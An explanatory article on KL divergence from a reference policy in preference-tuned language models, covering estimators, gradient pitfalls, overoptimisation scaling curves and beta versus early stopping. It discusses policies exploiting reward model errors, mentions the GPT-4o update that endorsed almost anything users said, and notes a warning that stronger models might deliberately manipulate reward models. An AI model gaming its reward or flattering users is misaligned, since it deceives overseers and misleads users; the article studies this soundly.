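# KL distance from the reference policy as a predictor of distribution shift in preference-tuned language models, and how beta trades off against training steps

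## What are the KL distance, the reference policy and beta?

Preference tuning adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher on a measure of human preference. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised training on example answers. The measure of preference is itself a trained model, and its scores are reliable only for some kinds of text. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from a fixed model, called the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a coefficient called beta sets its weight.

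Developers also monitor the KL divergence, and many take a high value as a sign that the tuned model has left the region where they can trust its reward signal and its earlier abilities. It takes experiments to find out whether they are right and whether raising beta achieves anything that a shorter training run would not, and both answers depend on what the KL divergence measures.

### From human comparisons to a tuned model

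A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, a "policy" is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

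*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out a recipe that much later work follows. The researchers, at OpenAI, sampled four continuations for each prompt from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked human labellers to pick the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the version now common, described in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the labeller sees two responses, and training adjusts the reward model until the gap between its two scores predicts the labeller's choice.

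The last step is reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. PPO also clips each update to keep the policy near its previous version. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty is measured from a fixed model. On a style task with 5,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time.

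The reference policy is usually the model after supervised training, although Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also serve. Without a reference, the policy with the highest expected reward is degenerate. Korbak points out that it puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward perfectly represents human preference. Researchers have seen this collapse reduce fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

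### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

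The KL distance is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference. The average runs over prompts and the tuned model's own responses, and the unit is the nat. At 3 nats, the tuned model's responses are, on geometric average, about 20 times more likely under the tuned model than under the reference.

KL divergence is only loosely a "distance", as Lambert notes, because it lacks some of the formal properties of one. In particular, its value changes when the two models are swapped. The objective uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy favours responses that the reference almost never generates. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's responses and is large when the policy has dropped responses that the reference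 often generates.

The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert's derivation of it is short. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Then define a normalising constant for each prompt, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The quantity to minimise turns into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

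$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}$ itself. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over beta. Korbak reads the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence. (DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.)

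Under this formula, a very large beta returns the reference policy, and a beta near zero returns the collapsed policy that Korbak describes. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Beta is in units of reward per nat, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, and the same beta can have different effects with reward models on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's samples to keep the scale of the reward consistent.

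The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach. A real run approaches that policy by sampling and stops before reaching it, and the network may be unable to represent it exactly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives response A with probability 0.70, B with 0.29 and C with 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With beta at 1, the reweighting multiplies A by $e^0 = 1$, B by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and C by $e^3 \approx 20$. The products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 1.69, gives the new probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of beta. Its last column gives the average quality of the responses if C is really worth 0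 instead of 3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL distance (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Average quality if C is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Beta = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Beta = 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.01 |

Because beta is in an exponent, halving it squares the advantage of C over A, from a factor of 20 to about 400 and then to about 160,000. Those two halvings take C from a minority response to nearly the only one.

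The KL distance in this example can't exceed the logarithm of 100, about 4.6 nats, because even a policy that always gives C is only 100 times likelier to give it than the reference is. Forward KL has no upper limit and keeps growing as the policy's probability of A approaches zero. The KL distance can be much larger for long responses. If the reference gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, and a policy that always writes it has a KL distance of about 100 nats.

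If the reward model is wrong about C, the average reward still climbs at every step, because the reward model computes it. Real quality rises from 0.29 to 0.47 with beta at 1, because some of the probability moved to B, which is a good response, but then falls and ends near zero. This is a small example of overoptimisation, in which, past a certain point, the proxy reward (the score being optimised) goes up while the gold reward (the score that stands for true quality) goes down.

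If C really is worth 3, the policy at 4.5 nats is close to the best available and the one at 0.30 nats misses most of the possible gain. The KL values are the same whether or not C is worth 3, because they depend only on the probabilities. Using KL distance as a warning therefore requires the further assumption that reward models tend to be wrong about responses far from the reference.

### Three meanings of "in distribution"

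People usually make that claim by saying that the policy has gone "out of distribution", a phrase with three meanings in this field. A response can be in distribution for the reward model, which can score it reliably because it was trained on similar text. A response can also be in distribution for the reference policy, which would plausibly produce it. Finally, the phrase can refer to whether the model keeps its behaviour on tasks outside the tuning data, such as whether a model tuned on summaries can still translate.

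KL distance measures how plausible the tuned policy's outputs are under the reference policy, and only on the prompts used for tuning. The KL penalty was originally meant mainly to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason, and added that the penalty encourages varied output and that in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the same main reason, saying that the policy should move far enough to improve, but not so far that training optimises the reward proxy where it is unreliable.

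If the labellers compared samples from the reference policy, it is reasonable to infer that the reward model can judge text that is plausible under that policy, because it was trained on such text. The inference can still fail for a response like C in the example, which the reference policy produces only once in a hundred samples and which would therefore seldom appear in the comparisons.

Refitting the reward model during training may also make it reliable at KL distances where it previously wasn't, even though the reference policy is unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues tested this kind of refitting, using new comparisons of the policy's own samples. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on comparisons of the original model's samples. Refitting made no difference on the style tasks.

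Ziegler and colleagues did not list preserving behaviour on other tasks as a purpose of the penalty, but it has since become one. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) include catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, among the problems the penalty should mitigate, along with reward overoptimisation and language drift. The formula does not guarantee that behaviour on other tasks is preserved, because it averages only over tuning prompts. Training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution, has no learned reward model to overoptimise, so the penalty needs a different justification there.

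### How a training run obtains the number

Training runs estimate the KL distance from samples rather than computing it exactly, because the definition sums over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) observe in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the set of possible responses is infinite and that no efficient shortcut is likely to exist for neural models. The policy generates a response, and the program records the log-probability that the policy and the reference policy each assign to every token. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the token's log-ratio. Summing the log-ratios over the tokens gives the log-ratio of the whole response, and averaging that over many responses and prompts estimates the KL distance.

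The whole-response KL is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length. Ziegler and colleagues ran one set of experiments at a target of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the same 8 nats is only 0.008 per token, which would be hard to notice in any one sentence. Some software reports the total and some the average per token, so two published figures are comparable only when the convention and the typical length are known. At equal drift per token, a policy that writes longer answers also incurs a larger penalty. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *ARMOR* that this is why developers of reasoning models, which write long answers, often move the penalty from the reward to the loss.

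Three formulas are commonly used to estimate KL divergence from a sample. They use the ratio $w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, where $y$ is a sampled response or token. The formulas and their names come from the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), which tested them on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL divergence is known. The table gives the results as multiples of the true value.

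| Estimator | Formula | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log w$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | $w - 1 - \log w$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The k1 formula applies the definition of KL distance to one sample. Its average is correct, but about half the samples in Schulman's test are negative, although the true KL distance never is, and when the policy is close to the reference, the noise is much larger than the distance being estimated. The k2 formula squares the logarithm, which makes every sample positive but introduces a bias that grows with distance. The k3 formula adds $w - 1$ to k1. The average of $w$ under the policy is 1, so this doesn't change the mean, and since $\log w$ never exceeds $w - 1$, the result is never negative.

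Schulman concluded from these tests that k3 looked strictly better than k2, and k3 has become a common choice in software. Amini and colleagues show that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1 and that its variance can be unbounded. The three-response example shows why. With beta at 1, the standard deviation of k3 for a single sample is 0.46 nats, half that of k1. With beta at 0.25, it is about 34 nats, against 0.8 for k1. At this lower beta, 99% of samples are response C, for which k3 gives 3.6 where the true distance is 4.5. The rest of the average comes largely from response A, which appears about once in 2,300 samples and for which k3 gives more than 1,600. A developer who monitors a far-drifted policy with k3 will usually see readings that are too low, with occasional enormous spikes.

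Amini and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the full next-token distributions the models already produce. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator computes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, instead of using only the probabilities of the sampled token. It is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. When they tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this estimator gave the least variable estimates of the methods they compared.

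All these formulas also assume that the samples come from the current policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the k3 average does not estimate either KL divergence when the tokens come from any other source. This affects large runs, which often train on responses from a slightly older copy of the policy.

### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

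A run needs the KL distance and its gradient, which shows how to change the network's weights to make the distance smaller. The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss. The older method puts it in the reward. The reward model's score arrives at the end of the response and the KL terms are spread over the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and the algorithm handles the total like any other reward. The newer method adds the KL estimate to the loss, which the software differentiates directly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that judges each response against others to the same prompt, made this method popular.

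The two are not equivalent, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. The KL distance depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each response and through which responses the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the log-ratio. Writing $\hat{k}$ for any unbiased estimator, the full gradient is

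$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat{k}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{k}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

and a penalty in the loss supplies only the left-hand term. For k1 that term averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and exerts no pull towards the reference at all, whatever the value of beta. For k3 it is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this divergence "reverse", the opposite of the usual convention in preference tuning.) For k2, the one estimator of the three with a biased value, it is the correct gradient of reverse KL.

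Penalizing forward KL leads to a different optimal policy, which Tang and Munos give as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with beta at 1, this policy gives C a probability of 62%, compared with 12% under the intended objective, and the KL distance is 2.2 nats instead of 0.30. With beta at 0.25, it gives A a probability of about 6%, while the intended objective gives A almost none. The same beta can therefore restrain the policy to quite different degrees, depending on which KL penalty the code implements.

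How much this matters in practice depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with beta at 0.001. The correct gradient and the k3 loss produced similar curves of reward against KL distance, which they attributed to the two divergences being nearly equal close to the reference. Differentiating k1 did worst, reaching any given reward only at a greater KL distance. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it and minimising only the KL divergence. The k3 loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

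Another error is that token-by-token losses ignore how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. In the same experiment, gradients that accounted for the whole sequence reduced the distance faster.

Shah and colleagues tried four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with checkable mathematics problems, at values of beta from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Expected gradient | Behaviour in training |
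|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of beta |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave consistently better models than k3 in the loss, but the size of the gain varied. For Qwen with beta at 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and under 4% on the sciences. The two settings were compared at the same beta, which does not give them the same KL distance, so part of the gain may come from how far each policy moved.

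In one experiment, Huang and colleagues took a mathematics model at its best checkpoint, made that checkpoint the reference and trained for 100 more steps at several values of beta. Raising beta cut reverse KL sharply and forward KL much less. They attribute this to reverse KL penalizing the policy for writing what the reference would not, but only slightly for abandoning what the reference would write. This result seems slightly at odds with their main runs, which put k3 in the loss and so act on forward KL at each token. Tang and Munos point out that the k3 loss compares the two models only along text that the policy itself has begun. The loss therefore has no effect on kinds of answer that the policy no longer starts, which probably explains the discrepancy.

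## Does quality peak at a predictable KL distance?

KL distance is useful as a warning only if developers can predict the distance at which quality starts to fall. The best evidence that they can comes from experiments OpenAI researchers published in 2022, which used a large reward model in place of human judges. The researchers fitted simple formulas to the rise and fall of quality, and one formula predicted measurements outside the range used to choose it. But the formulas also imply that even a slight change in the reward model moves the peak a long way.

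### Early evidence from summaries and dialogue

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports an earlier measurement that used human judges. The team tuned language models to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with a KL penalty. To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained policies at different values of beta and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. One policy reached 250 nats. Summaries in this task had fewer than 48 tokens, so the average token contributed more than 5.2 nats, making it over 180 times more likely under the tuned policy than under the reference.

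Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned dialogue models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL distance for much of training.

Their explanation is based on small changes to the reference policy. The KL distance is zero at the reference and can't be negative, so a small change of size $\delta$ in the policy adds a distance proportional to $\delta^2$. The reference hasn't been optimised for this reward, so the reward changes in proportion to $\delta$. The gain in reward therefore grows with the square root of the distance, and doubling it takes four times the KL. When beta is large, the formula for the optimal policy gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation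 of the reward over the reference policy's responses.

This relation concerns the proxy reward, which may be wrong. To find out when it went wrong, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers cautioned that the two reward models might share some mistakes, in which case the gap would understate the problem.

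### The gold reward model experiment

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the standard of quality. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

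They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the outcome. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The researchers shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still defines a new distribution over responses, and Stiennon and colleagues give its KL distance exactly:

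$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For any response, let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that have a lower proxy reward. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of n draws. This density is also the probability ratio in the KL distance, so the distance is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over best-of-n draws, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ is $-1/n$, the distance equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and only 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

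Write $d$ for the square root of the KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Each combination of method and reward model has its own fitted constants a and b. The term $a\,d$ is the same square-root law that Bai and colleagues saw in the proxy reward, and the other term is a loss that eventually exceeds $a\,d$.

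The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because someone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. However, the sixtyfold increase in n raised the maximum $d$ by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. The researchers chose it by experimenting with their full set of curves, then checked it by fitting only the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest. It can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite there, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. Neither formula follows from a theory of how reward models fail, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy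 reward.

### Where the peaks lie

Each peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the location of the peak. Its height is $a^2/(4b)$.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so

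$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The KL distance at the peak is $d_{\text{peak}}^2$. For reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of a to b, so small changes in either constant can move it a long way. The table shows this with illustrative constants that do not come from the paper.

| a | b | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 20 nats | Gold reward at 35 nats |
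|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 13 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 20 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 35 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.60 |

Lowering b by 10%, from 0.30 to 0.27, raises the KL distance at the peak by about 75%. The same change in the best-of-n formula raises it by only 23%. A developer who measured a peak at 20 nats with one reward model should therefore not expect a peak at the same distance with the next, even if the two models are nearly equally good.

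The error may still reduce gold reward only slightly, because the curve is flat near the top, as the last two columns show. A run that stops at $t$ times $d_{\text{peak}}$ gets a fraction $t(1 - \log t)$ of the best gold reward, whatever the constants are. Stopping at half the KL distance of the peak gives 95% of the maximum, and stopping at twice the distance gives 92%. Further from the peak, overshooting loses much more reward than undershooting. A quarter of the distance still gives 85%, but four times the distance gives 61%, and at about 7.4 times the policy is no better than before tuning. A developer who has to reuse an old KL budget with a new reward model is therefore better off setting it too low than too high.

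The flatness also makes the peak hard to find. If the true value of b is 0.30, gold reward differs by less than 5% between 20 and 35 nats, which a small human evaluation could easily miss. Extrapolating from early measurements is also hard, because a 10% error in b is enough to move the predicted peak from 20 nats to 35.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every reward model, while b fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the reward model's parameter count grew. Policies tuned against larger reward models therefore reached a higher peak in quality, at a larger KL distance. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with reward model size. Someone who has fitted the constants for a few sizes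 can use these trends to estimate the peak for another size trained on the same comparisons.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. The researchers tested this most fully with a reward model of 12 million parameters, and the constants followed a less regular trend than they did with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

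The researchers proposed that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons might allow the same amount of optimisation before quality declines, regardless of how each model reached that error. They found what they call weak evidence for this. If this is confirmed, developers could use held-out error, which they already measure, to decide when an old KL budget still applies.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. These results held with both a small and a large reward model, but they rest on only two policy sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain,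 so a peak found with one optimisation method does not carry over to the other.

### Why quality turns down

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The adage covers several mechanisms, and not all of them would produce a peak.

Random error in the reward model would not make quality peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls, as Gao and colleagues prove for this case.

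They attribute the reversal mainly to errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when extra text no longer helps. Optimisation then moves the policy towards such responses. On this account, b measures how badly the reward model fails outside its training data, which fits with b falling as reward models grow. This is an interpretation of the fitted constants, which they did not test separately.

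*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a small example to show how such an error can arise. A prompt has three possible responses, the first worth 1 and the other two worth 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the standard model of their choices, labellers pick the first response over either of the others 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the only comparison involving the third response goes the wrong way.

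If the third response wins its comparison and loses no others, training will keep raising its score towards infinity, because each increase improves the fit to the recorded choices. A policy optimised against this reward model ends up always giving a worthless answer.

For a small set of responses, the formula for the optimal policy gives the whole curve. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r$ the true one and $\pi_\beta$ the optimal policy for $\hat r$ at a given beta. Then

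$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[\hat r(y)] - \log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}, \qquad R(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[r(y)].$$

Lowering beta gives a curve of true reward against KL distance. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for 1/beta, and its formula for the true reward has a stray factor of $\lambda$.) The three-response table in the previous section is an example, and it includes an overrated response that the reference policy rarely gives.

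The bandit example differs in that Zhu and colleagues, whose simulations use 10 and 20 responses, gave the reference policy an equal chance of producing each response. With three responses and a reference of this kind, a policy that always gives the best answer and one that always gives the overrated answer are both at a KL distance of log 3, or 1.1 nats, because the reference is equally likely to produce either answer. The two answers differ in how many comparisons the labellers made of each. KL distance can therefore serve as a proxy for a lack of comparisons only when the labellers judged samples from the reference.

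Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to replace each recorded choice, after each pass through the reward model's training data, with a blend of that choice and the model's own predicted probability. Scores for pairs with many comparisons stay close to their correct values, while scores for pairs with few stay near their starting values. They tested this on a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 125-million-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With ordinary reward model training, gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps of PPO. With the blended labels, it was still rising when the runs ended. They attribute the fall to noise in pairs with few comparisons, but say that systematic bias in human preferences, which their method would not remove, may also contribute.

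### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The gold model's scores are also sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct and got a gold score of 0.48. At an intermediate n, the gold score fell to −0.34 for an answer about tornadoes. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a definition of a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, so a policy near the peak can still have become worse on some of them.

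The curve for human judges could differ from the synthetic one. The proxy and gold models are both reward models built on the same architecture, and they may share mistakes that people would notice, in which case the gold curve would look better than a human one at the same distance. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The researchers used one family of prompts, although they report similar-looking results in a web-search setting, and they mostly kept PPO's default settings. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold once models can. The largest policy they tested had 6 billion parameters, so this warning applies to much of what developers now train.

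Lambert describes a commercial case in *Lecture 9* of his course on preference tuning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other training signals. The new version did well on standard benchmarks and test users preferred it, although some expert testers thought it felt wrong. The human feedback was itself the faulty proxy, and a gold reward model can't reveal that kind of error. Lambert reports no KL distance, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring it would have helped.

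### Fresh comparisons and later replications

Quality may fall because the reward model lacks comparisons of the kind of text the policy now writes. If so, retraining it on such comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues did, should move the peak to a larger KL distance. Bai and colleagues tested this by gathering new comparisons of responses from tuned policies, retraining the reward model and tuning again from the start. To rule out the effect of having more data, they compared two runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. One used only the original data, and the other used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n samples and comparisons of samples from tuned policies. Human judges clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

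Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how large such gains should be. Split a run of total length $d$ into k rounds, each covering $d/k$, and retrain the reward model between rounds. Assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the square-root distances add up. Each round then contributes $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. With the illustrative constants of 0.75 and 0.30, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.34 to about 3.2. Under the formula, the peak also moves to $k$ times the old $d_{\text{peak}}$, which is $k^2$ times the old KL distance, and the gold reward there is $k$ times the old peak reward. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers say the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough.

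*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found smaller returns in a later experiment. It ran four rounds of tuning on a 410-million-parameter policy, with proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and eight random seeds for most configurations. In the first round, the average gold score rose and then fell as KL distance grew, dropping sharply below zero past about 200 nats. Responses could run to 256 tokens, so this is at least about 0.8 nats per token. After four rounds, policies that had restarted from the reference each time kept a positive score even at large distances. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation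 remained after the fourth.

These results do not refute the formula for iterated tuning, because the rounds were not short slices of one longer run. Each round lasted 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimise, and the most successful variant restarted from the reference policy each time, so its distances did not accumulate. The variant closer to the formula's assumptions continued from the previous round's policy, but it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The predicted gain therefore seems to require stopping each round before its peak. Wolf and colleagues did not fit Gao and colleagues' curves to their data, so their experiment supports the general shape but not the specific formulas.

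They also found some direct evidence that reward models get worse with distance. Besides average scores, they compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at high KL distances, fastest in the first round, when the reward model had seen only the reference policy's responses.

Even a well-fitted curve describes an average over runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares a new training algorithm with PPO, plots the reward model's score against final KL distance for runs with different penalties. The score did not rise steadily with distance, which the paper attributes to substantial statistical noise in training. This score is only a proxy for quality, and it should be easier to predict than quality itself because training optimises it directly.

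## Is a larger beta the same as fewer training steps?

A developer can keep a policy short of the peak in quality by ending the run early, or by adding a KL penalty that holds the policy back while training continues. If both routes lead to the same policy at the same KL distance, beta is only another way of choosing when to stop. The one experiment that compared whole curves of gold reward found no difference between the two routes. An idealised model of training explains why they should agree and helps show where later experiments depart from it.

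### Gold reward with and without a penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement-learning experiments without a KL penalty, but they repeated one PPO run with several values of beta. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. Gold reward plotted against KL distance followed the same curve in every run, so beta affected gold reward only by changing how far the policy moved. With larger penalties, the distance levelled off as training went on, and the gold reward settled earlier. Gao and colleagues call this effect "akin to early stopping".

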